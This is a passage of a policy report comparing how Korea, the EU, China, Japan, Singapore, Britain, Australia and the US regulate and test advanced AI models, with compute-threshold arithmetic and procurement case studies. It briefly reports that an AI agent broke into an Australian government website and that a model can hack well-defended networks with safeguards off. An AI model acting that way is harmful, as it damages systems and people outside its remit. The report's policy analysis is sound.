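Article 32 sets out the safety duties. As 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and operates a system. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report to the science minister on what it has done. Assessing the risks of an advanced model would be hard without testing it, but Article 32 doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark, and the company doesn't have to involve the institute.

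Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarizes the September 2025 drafts of the detailed rules, which add deadlines. A company would report within three months of confirming that the duties apply to its system, within one month of a major change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious accident. After that it would report every year. If the ministry kept these deadlines, it could receive the first report on a new model long after the public had started using the model.

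The drafts also came with guidelines on red teaming and monitoring, but these are not binding. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the final guidelines as interpretive. A company can therefore largely decide for itself how thoroughly to test its model.

### What happens if a company ignores them

The law firm Cooley lists four things the ministry can fine a company for: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative, defying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. Breaching the safety duties isn't on the list, so the ministry would first have to investigate under Article 40 and order the company to stop or correct the breach. It could impose a fine only if the company ignored the order, up to a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300 in January 2026).

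The order matters more than the fine. According to Cooley, the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, and a company that wants to stay in Korea would probably comply. But if a large foreign developer refused, the fine would barely affect its finances.

Even this procedure is mostly on hold, because the ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, says the ministry makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* also lists damage to the nation as an exception.

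This is an awkward rule for a testing body, whose job is to find a danger before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the institute showed that a model could plan an attack on a hospital network, but nobody had yet used it to do so. The ministry might decide that nothing exceptional had happened and leave the matter to the company.

*'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026), a column by a lawyer, stresses that the government has deferred the penalties but not companies' obligations. A careful company will therefore prepare its documents now, if only because it may have to show them later.

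### Whether any model is covered

The safety duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs, use cutting-edge AI technology, and risk having a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

When the act took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met all three conditions, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The amount of computing can't easily explain this. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, five times the Korean threshold, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Either the ministry didn't accept outside estimates, or it thought even such models failed one of the other two conditions.

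The government doesn't seem to have announced a change of mind. 김 set out the three conditions again in November 2026 without naming a model that met them. But the January view has become much harder to defend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is cutting-edge by any ordinary meaning, and the British institute has shown that it can break into a well-defended network by itself when its safeguards are off, so it is hard to argue that it doesn't pose a serious risk to people's safety. Outsiders can only estimate the figure that determines whether it meets the compute condition.

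Officials called the safety duties a world first, which is also doubtful. The EU's duties for the most advanced models had applied since August 2025, although the European Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaching them.

Korea's act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, based on how a company uses a system rather than how much computing went into it. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists the areas covered, including health care, hiring, loans, policing and schools. A company in one of these areas has to manage risks, explain results, protect users and keep a human in charge. Localized tests could fit better under these duties than under the ones based on computing, since a hiring tool that mishandles Korean applications can do harm however small the model is.

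But Jie reports that in January the government believed no Korean service was covered by these duties either. One reason is that the government doesn't count a system as high-impact if a human makes the final decision. The lawyer warns companies in the column not to rely on this when the human only approves the AI's ranking. A company must assess before launch whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if it isn't sure.

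With so few systems covered, most Korean testing is voluntary. Kim Myung-joo told 김 that the institute had taken part in assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. These may have been checks of services built on existing models, so they don't necessarily conflict with the ministry's statement to Money Today in August that the institute had evaluated no model before release. Article 30 of the act also covers testing and certification, but its title in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English list (2026) begins with "Support for", which suggests that the article doesn't require them. Certificates may still matter to public buyers. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026) reports that an amendment in July created a new confirmation scheme for them.

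### One model under two thresholds

The EU AI Act also has a compute threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is a tenth of Korea's, though people sometimes treat the two as the same. Both thresholds refer to the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. Some summaries of the Korean rule wrongly add "per second", which would measure the computers' speed.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a fair estimate:

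training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

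6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

This is nine times the EU's threshold and 10 percent below Korea's. With about 33.4 trillion tokens, the same model would be over both.

The formula gives these results for three real models, using figures their developers published:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOPs | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (Korea)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
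| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Training A.X K1, which came from Korea's program to build its own models, took about one-fiftieth of the computing needed to reach the Korean threshold. Korea's safety duties would therefore apply to American companies long before Korean ones. This partly supports ITIF's suspicion that the act is harder on foreigners, but the reason is that American companies train larger models.

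When a model's training compute is close to the legal threshold, the method of measuring it can decide whether the law applies. Korea's draft guidelines allow companies to calculate the total in theory, estimate it statistically or work it out from hardware records. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips for 130 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips do useful work at 40 percent of their full speed, the total is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, below the Korean threshold of 10²⁶. At 45 percent, the total is just over the threshold. A company that didn't want to be covered would have a reason to prefer the lower figure, and the ministry would need good engineers to challenge that figure.

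The formula also leaves out some of the computing that goes into a model. Developers now use a lot of computing to train models further after the initial training on text, and to generate training data with other models. The less of this a regulator counts, the more models will fall outside the rules.

The thresholds also have different legal effects. Under the EU act, a model above 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. Korea's law covers a system only if it is above 10²⁶ FLOPs and meets the other two conditions, so even a dangerous system is exempt if it falls below the threshold.

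This matters most for efficient models. The two Chinese open-weight models in the British institute's hacking comparison were only months behind the leading closed ones. If their developers used as little compute as DeepSeek did for V3, the Korean duties would not apply to either model, and the European duties would apply only if the Commission designated the models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) avoids this problem by defining advanced AI by its capabilities, with no compute threshold. But under that definition, someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, and a company can't calculate the answer in advance.

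### The EU AI Office can insist

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission's AI Office may therefore learn of a model while it is still in training.

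Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Around the time they release a model, signatories send the AI Office a report on its risks, and in many cases they have to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

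The AI Office can check a developer's results itself. Under Article 91 it can demand documents. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers can be fined for refusing access as well as for breaching their duties.

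For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A fine that large gives a developer that would prefer not to be tested a reason to accept testing, and Britain and Korea have no comparable penalty.

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026). An amendment had just delayed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices until August 2028. It didn't delay the powers over general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the AI Office's position is strongest with newer ones.

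Four months after it got these powers, the AI Office doesn't seem to have publicly forced an evaluation on an unwilling developer. That isn't surprising, because it would normally ask for documents first, and most large developers have signed the code. But it means nobody knows how well the powers work. A developer could challenge a demand for access in court, and the model might be obsolete before the court ruled.

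The act also doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's permission before releasing a model, though the office can act against a model on the European market. If the American government again asked companies not to share unreleased models with foreigners, the AI Office would probably have to wait for the release. After that, it would be much better placed than Britain to get access, because a company that refused would risk a fine and possibly the loss of its European business.

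Korean companies have to follow Europe's rules if they want to sell advanced models there. *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues at Korea's AI Safety Institute, translates the European code of practice and explains it in Korean. A successful Korean developer would cross the European threshold well before the Korean one, so this guide may become useful sooner than any guide to Article 32.

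Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, told 이 and 남 that the EU's rules would have little immediate effect in Korea. But Choi thought the government might refer to the EU's more specific criteria when it revises the parts of the AI Basic Act on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

### Japan and Singapore rely on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with government policy on AI but sets no penalty if they don't. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. It also writes voluntary guidelines.

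The act requires no one to test a model and gives Japan's AI Safety Institute no right to test one. If the institute reports a bad result, a ministry might call the developer. That call may influence large companies in Japan, which often follow official guidance they could legally ignore. It is less likely to sway a foreign developer with no staff in Tokyo. The act does put a headquarters led by the prime minister in charge of AI policy, which could give the institute a powerful audience for its findings.

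Singapore has chosen not to pass a general AI law. It publishes voluntary frameworks and free testing tools such as Moonshot, and in 2025 it ran a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialist testing firms. Other laws still apply, so a bank that uses a chatbot has to satisfy the financial regulator, whatever model the chatbot is built on.

Supporters of this approach usually argue that the science of testing is too immature to write into law. The Network's exercises partly support this argument. In the 2024 pilot, if the legal pass mark in school math had been 95 percent, the same model would at first have passed in one country and failed in two others. A voluntary framework can also change within weeks. But it cannot compel developers to be tested, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to decline.

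Singapore also shows that a country can be good at testing without a law. It has played a larger part in the Network's joint exercises than Korea, whose institute is backed by statute.

### China has a pass mark

China is the only one of the five to require a test with fixed numbers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard in effect since November 2025, describes how to do the assessment.

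The company, or a testing firm it hires, needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Required result |
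|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The company also repeats the first test with automated checks, and has to sample its training data.

The requirement in the last row is sensible, and other countries could copy it. A company can't pass with a model that refuses everything, which some of the local models in XL-SafetyBench came close to doing. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system and history, so it has to discuss politics in a way the regulator accepts.

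The 90 percent rule has a weakness because it averages across all risks. If 50 of a company's 2,000 questions concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could fail all of these, lose only 2.5 percentage points and still pass, even if that risk mattered most to its users.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but the registration requirement gives it force. The regulator receives the company's assessment and can test the service itself before deciding whether to register it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. A company can't lawfully offer such a service to the public in China without registration, which is a stronger sanction than anything in Korea's act.

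Even so, China's registration test does little to address the dangers that most worry the British institute. It measures what a service writes in answer to questions, not how well a model can break into a network. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A Korean who downloads a Chinese open-weight model gets no protection from the registration system, and is unlikely to want the part of the test that measures agreement with the Chinese government.

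### New duties in Australia and the American states

Australia is among the governments planning or introducing tougher rules for advanced AI. 김 reports that it intends to require independent evaluation and accident reporting, and to create a dedicated regulator. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government thought it had received too little information, and published its review of the incident together with its plan for the law.

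Australia hasn't yet decided which models the law will cover or when it will start. An independent evaluation could mean a test by the national institute, by a private firm or by an evaluator the developer picks and pays. If the institute ran the tests, it would have much more power than it has now, but letting developers pick and pay their evaluators might change very little.

In the United States, California requires large developers to publish how they manage safety, and protects employees who report dangers. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California uses the same threshold as Korea, 10²⁶ FLOPs, but without Korea's extra conditions about cutting-edge technology and broad harm, so a company can have duties in California for a model that Korean officials consider exempt. Neither state requires developers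 to let a government institute test their models.

안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend Korea's AI Basic Act proposed between June 22 and August 3. One, from Kim Sung-won and nine other members, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which would address the act's gap for efficient models that stay below the compute threshold. Another would make companies limit in advance what an AI agent may do.

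The government is in less of a hurry to legislate. On November 6, Korea's national AI strategy council decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws instead of writing new ones, and should clarify companies' present duties before adding more. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, explains that the council was responding to the 477 bills mentioning AI that members of the current National Assembly had proposed in about 29 months. The council would still support fast legislation if a threat to people's lives or rights became real and existing laws couldn't deal with it. It also wants a separate law for defense and national security, which the AI Basic Act doesn't cover.

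### Whose test can bind a company

Of the bodies this report calls national institutes, only the EU's AI Office can issue binding orders to developers based on its own tests. China's test is also binding, but the company runs it and the internet regulator makes the decision, so the requirement gives no particular force to a national institute's work. Korea's act recognizes and funds an institute but gives its findings no legal effect. Japan and Singapore fund their institutes through ordinary budgets, and the institutes' findings are not binding.

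Korea is closer to a binding test than this may suggest. The minister can already investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, and the institute has people who can test a model, but the two are not linked. The National Assembly could let the institute test any system covered by Article 32 and require the minister to respond to the institute's findings in writing within a fixed time. The minister could still disagree with them.

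That would fit Kim Myung-joo's view that the institute should supply evidence and leave the decisions to others. The link would have no effect unless the ministry accepted that at least one model is covered.

Many other countries have the same gap between having an institution and being able to use it. The World Internet Conference compared public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting accidents and near misses. Experts from Chinese institutions wrote much of the assessment, and public documents can miss what a government does in private. The pattern is still plausible, because a government can open an institute on a modest budget but needs a law, good evidence and a willingness to be sued to make a company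 withdraw a popular product.

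## How does public purchasing turn tests into market rules?

A government that can't order a company to take a test can still refuse to buy from companies that haven't taken it. This can turn a voluntary test into a market rule. First, a ministry asks bidders for a test result or a certificate, and suppliers get one because they want the contract. Then banks, hospitals and other private buyers, which have few testers of their own, ask for the same certificate so they don't have to do the checking themselves. A company can still legally refuse the test, but it loses a lot of customers.

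The second step depends on whether a certificate is worth its cost. Suppose a certificate costs 30 million won and a contract would bring a profit of 200 million. The certificate is worth getting if it raises the company's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. A company that can use the same certificate to bid for ten such contracts needs only 1.5 points per bid. Large suppliers will therefore find the test cheap, while small ones may give up unless the state helps them. Korea's AI Basic Act gives small firms priority for support, but ITIF wants to abolish that priority.

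The resulting rule can only be as good as the test it is based on. If ministries ask for a document that any company can write about itself, private buyers will copy that requirement too.

### What Korean law asks of public buyers

Two articles of the AI Basic Act could start this process. One of them, Article 30, supports the certification of AI safety and trustworthiness. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes this certification as voluntary, but Article 30 also directs public bodies to consider certified products first when they want to use high-impact AI.

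Article 35 does the same for products that have been assessed for their effect on people's basic rights. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, agencies "must give priority to systems that had an impact assessment conducted on them". The Korean wording is a little softer, because an agency may still buy another product after considering an assessed one first. The act also doesn't specify how much weight the preference carries. An extra point out of 100 would rarely change who wins a contract, but excluding all unassessed products would change the market quickly.

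Both preferences apply only to high-impact AI. In CSET's translation, this includes systems that public bodies use for decisions affecting the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service. But officials don't count a system as high-impact if a human makes the final decision, so an agency may be able to avoid the preferences by having an employee approve each result.

Korea's Public Procurement Service, which buys for the government, is developing criteria for buying AI because traditional purchasing standards don't suit it, the OECD reports. The criteria will cover performance, reliability, transparency and risk management, and are also meant to help AI suppliers enter the market. If risk management is worth only a few points and has no minimum score, a supplier can make up for a bad result there with a lower price or a faster model.

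### The Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project

The Korean government has already used tests to choose AI suppliers in its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, known in Korea as Dokpamo. The project gives Korean companies computing power to develop their own models and eliminates teams over several rounds. This is closer to a research grant than a purchase, but it strongly influences which models the public will get.

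Four teams competed in the second round, which ended in August 2026. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, describes the scoring:

| Part | Points | What it measured or who judged |
|---|---|---|
| International index | 25 | Nine tests combined by the company Artificial Analysis |
| Korean benchmark | 15 | Seven areas tested by the National Information Society Agency (NIA) |
| Experts | 35 | Ten outside experts on strategy and technology, results and plans, and wider benefits |
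| Expert users | 15 | 49 heads of AI startups |
| General public | 10 | 185 people, chosen at random within quotas for age and sex |

SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research advanced, and the startup Motif Technologies was eliminated. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, notes that Motif had done very well on global benchmarks. It had led the international index by ten points.

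| Team | Total (of 100) | Users (of 25) | Everything else (of 75) | International index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 70.6 | 19.1 | 51.5 | 35 |
| Upstage | 69.9 | 18.1 | 51.8 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | 69.0 | 18.9 | 50.1 | 31 |
| Motif | 65.8 | 14.1 | 51.7 | 47 |

The fourth column subtracts the user score from the total. Without the user scores, Motif would have come second and LG last. The index made much less difference because the ministry seems to have divided each index score by four, which reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about four points.

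Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, gave the same explanation in 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. Ryu acknowledged Motif's benchmark results but said it had done worse than the others on usability, which carried a lot of weight.

There was some reason to doubt how well Motif's model worked for Koreans. Kim (2026), in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation*, reports that a public test version garbled the Korean national anthem and mixed in meaningless English words. But Upstage's test version produced a made-up fourth verse, and Upstage still advanced.

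Motif at first accepted the result, but nine days later it filed an objection, although it ruled out taking part in the third round (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). Its best argument is that the users knew which company had made each model. A longtime SK Telecom customer may trust its chatbot more than one from a startup they have never heard of. Nobody has shown how much this affected the scores, but the users decided who had to leave, so even a moderate effect could have mattered.

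김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reports that the ministry and the remaining teams are discussing a blind test for the third round. The government has pointed out that users might identify a model by asking it questions. Some users wouldn't try, though, and others would guess wrong. The teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry plans to finish the round in mid-February.

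### When companies train for the test

Once a test decides who gets public money, companies have a reason to train their models for it. An American data company, AfterQuery, reportedly offered teams in the Korean project data and methods that could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. Kim writes that Motif admitted buying data related to the international index but denied training its model just to score well on it. Motif pointed out that it had also done well in categories where the data didn't help.

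The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorization. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, quotes an industry source's objection that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers. It can look for suspicious patterns in those answers but can't check what the developer used for training.

In September, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20 to 40 percent. This should help, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Co-founder George Cameron said the change had nothing to do with Motif (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*).

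The same revision moved OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from below one of Meta's models to second place, although the model itself had not changed. That is acceptable in a magazine ranking, but in a tender a supplier could lose a contract because someone else revised an index. A ministry that uses an outside index should at least name the version in advance.

Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, would use such indexes only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score. Lee argues in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, that Korea's budget will otherwise go toward climbing a foreign leaderboard. Lee also wants to replace users' impressions with measurements that others can repeat, such as response time and running costs. That would make the scores more reliable, but it would miss factual errors, such as getting the national anthem wrong.

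Using the same human judges repeatedly creates another problem. Their experience is useful, but a supplier that learns what a few frequent judges like has an advantage that has little to do with its product. When Motif joined the project late through an additional selection, five of the eight judges for that selection had already served in earlier rounds, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. The agency that runs the competition has 7,521 registered judges, but 57 percent of them did no judging in five years, while 320 people did 38 percent of the work.

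### How much safety counted

The NIA benchmark covered safety, mathematics, knowledge, understanding long texts, reliability, Korean, and following instructions. If all seven areas had equal weight, safety was worth 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1 points out of 100.

None of the nine tests in the international index is a safety test, though one checks whether a model makes up facts. The experts' published criteria don't mention safety either. Users considered whether answers were accurate and helpful, so they may have marked down any harmful answers they happened to see.

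With equal weights, LG could have scored zero on safety and still finished ahead of Motif, with at least 66.9 points. The models probably did better than that on safety, since the teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on the whole NIA benchmark. But the best team scored only 13.4, so the benchmark did little to separate them.

The judges also checked whether each model met a minimum standard of originality, meaning that the team had developed it itself. The published criteria set no minimum for safety. Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated models for the project, but the scoring breakdown gives no separate points for its results. To make safety count, the ministry could have also required models to pass the institute's evaluation, which would have given the institute some of the influence that the AI Basic Act does not give it.

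### "AI for All"

In the summer of 2026, Korea's science ministry invited bids for "AI for All", a free chatbot and set of AI agents for everyone in the country. Six bidders applied, each led by a Korean company. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry chose three consortiums on August 28 and planned to launch the service by the end of the year. The consortiums share 512 Nvidia B200 chips, and the government will help pay for the service from 2027.

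The tender required at least 50 percent of the models in the service to be Korean models that met the foundation model project's criteria, and at least 30 percent to be Korean models from other companies. Foreign models could make up no more than 20 percent, according to 서 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*. 박 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* that bidders could score higher by using more Korean models.

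According to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, officials said they would allow foreign models only for functions that Korean ones can't easily provide, such as very difficult reasoning. A model could count as Korean even if its developer had lost in the foundation model project, provided the model met the originality standard.

This example shows the first two steps of the mechanism. The government wrote a standard for one competition, then made it a condition of another, and companies assembled the models they needed to qualify. But the standard measures a model's origin, not its safety, and no safety test has had the same success in Korea.

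Ten days after dropping Motif from one program, the ministry picked a consortium that plans to offer Motif's models to the whole country. 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*, report that the consortium, led by the telecom company KT, plans to use models from Motif and Upstage along with its own.

Two news reports differ by one Korean syllable on whether the presentation round scored safety. According to 서, 안 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논*, the round gave 50 points for convenience and a plan to attract users, 30 for the quality and *anjeongseong* (stability) of the service, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry. But 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*, calls the 30-point criterion quality and *anjeonseong* (safety). If the criterion was safety, then safety and quality together were worth at most 30 points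 in that round. If it was stability, safety may not have had any points of its own.

The ministry withheld the scores and rankings at the bidders' request, so outsiders can't work it out from the results. This is a strange concession for a publicly funded program. It also prevents private buyers, such as banks, from learning from the government's assessment.

Two companies that sell AI testing, Selectstar and AIM Intelligence, belong to SK Telecom's winning consortium. They may well make the service safer, but a company can hardly judge its own consortium's product independently, so somebody else should do any test that the government relies on. Because Korea has few good testing firms, this conflict will probably come up again.

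### Singapore has testers but few forced customers

Singapore has started by building up the testing market. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework with software that companies can use to check an AI system against 11 principles, such as fairness and transparency. The resulting report combines technical tests with checks of how the company manages the system. It has no pass mark and doesn't certify that a product is safe.

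The foundation behind AI Verify also ran the 2025 pilot, in which 17 organizations worked with 16 testing firms. It then opened a permanent "sandbox" where companies can have their applications tested and get advice. These programs help buyers understand what they can learn from a test, and help testing firms understand what buyers need.

AIDX is one of the firms that hope to benefit. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*, reports that AIDX's software lets a customer choose a model and version, then test separately for risks such as threatening content or leaks of personal data. The software scores each result from 1 to 5, with low marks for dangerous content and high marks for properly refusing a dangerous request.

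A buyer could easily put such a score in a contract, such as a minimum of 4 on personal data. But another firm's 4 may mean something different, so a fair tender would have to specify the questions and scoring rules as well as the minimum score. Singapore's government could do this for its own purchases without passing a general AI law. Until large buyers ask for tests, companies will take them mainly when they expect a good result or are worried about a bad one.

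### Japan gives buyers a checklist

In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency published a guideline for ministries that buy and use generative AI. It told each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and provided checklists for choosing suppliers and writing contracts. Ministries can ask an expert board for advice on riskier projects.

The checklists make officials ask suppliers how they protect data and deal with harmful answers, questions many buyers might otherwise forget. But a checklist is weaker than a test because a supplier can describe good procedures and still have a bad product. The guideline doesn't require a certificate or a result from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute already writes guides to evaluation, so a ministry could ask bidders to follow one and submit the results. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to follow a voluntary guide, even though Japan's AI law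 has no penalties.

### Britain might favor its own testers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal for "sovereign assurance" would create demand for British testing firms. The AI Security Institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. Public buyers could then choose from a list of approved testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect the certificate to help these firms win private contracts too, the third step of the mechanism.

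The preference would be for British testers, so a hospital could still buy an American model if a British firm had tested it. This preference is easier to justify than a quota for British models, because a tester may need security clearance and detailed knowledge of a power station's defenses. Still, a foreign tester with the same skills could reasonably complain if its nationality alone kept it off the list.

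The plan would also give British firms a less obvious advantage, because they could hire people who already know Inspect, the institute's testing software, and work with the team that develops it. If British tenders required Inspect, foreign firms could still download it for free, but they would have less influence over the next version.

For now this is only a proposal. The government has an £11 million fund for new assurance technology, but the institute is a research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. The institute would also need to stay independent of the firms, because it may find it difficult to report poor work by a company it helped become a trusted supplier.

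### American buyers ask for neutrality and documents

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write this requirement into contracts. Suppliers must provide basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can end the contract if the supplier doesn't fix a violation.

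Suppliers must meet these conditions to sell to one of the largest customers in the world, but the conditions don't require a particular score or a test by the government's own testing center. Agencies may ask for evaluation results when they need more detail. A supplier can therefore meet much of the requirement with documentation, and an agency that suspects bias has to decide for itself how to measure it.

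The American rules could influence other countries if developers adjust the models they sell everywhere. Developers could instead make a separate version for the US government, and buyers in other countries would see no change. Outsiders can't tell which is happening unless companies publish what they changed.

The United States also prefers domestic products. In April 2025, the budget office told agencies to use AI developed and produced in the United States as much as the law allows. It set no percentage, unlike the Korean tender. Agencies would probably buy American anyway, because American companies make most of the strongest models.

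### Whether the rules favor domestic firms

The rules of "AI for All" clearly favored domestic companies. A foreign developer could supply at most a fifth of the models, however well its models did in any test. All six lead bidders, including the three winners, were Korean, so it's impossible to tell from the awards whether the judges were also biased. The quotas alone may have kept foreign companies from trying.

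International trade rules limit such preferences, but those limits may not apply here. Korea, Japan, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU all belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. For the contracts it covers, members must not discriminate against each other's suppliers or demand domestic content, and their technical requirements must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. But the agreement has exceptions for national security, and it doesn't cover grants and similar assistance.

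Korea could argue that giving chips to the three consortiums is assistance rather than a purchase. That argument may become harder to make in 2027, when the government starts paying the costs of a service it has specified in detail. There doesn't seem to have been a ruling on an AI program like this one, so nobody can be sure what would count as assistance.

A test can also keep foreign companies out without mentioning nationality, as Korea's security certificate for cloud computing did. From 2016, cloud providers needed the certificate to sell to public bodies, and it required them to keep government systems physically separate from other customers' systems. The big American providers save money by sharing equipment among customers, and for years none of them got the certificate. Korea relaxed the condition for less sensitive systems in 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft became the first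 foreign provider to qualify, and Google and Amazon followed in 2025.

The cloud certificate had a real security purpose, which makes such cases hard to judge. A Korean-language safety test would have one too, but an American company could pass it much more easily than it could meet a rule requiring separate buildings or machines. The evidence so far suggests that quotas and technical conditions threaten foreign AI companies more than test questions about local issues such as jeonse fraud do.

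No public figures seem to allow a proper comparison for ordinary AI purchases. Governments often publish who won a contract and for how much, but rarely who else bid, which tests each bidder took, or whether a company stayed away because of a requirement. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether a domestic company won because the rules favored it or because it offered the better product.

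### What would settle it

Korea could measure the effect of company names in the third round by showing them to half of the users and hiding them from the other half. With about 185 members of the public, or just over 90 in each half, the ministry would have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 points or more on a team's average, if people's marks typically vary by about two points out of ten. This would tell the ministry more than making the whole test blind, because any change in marks since August could also come from changes in the models.

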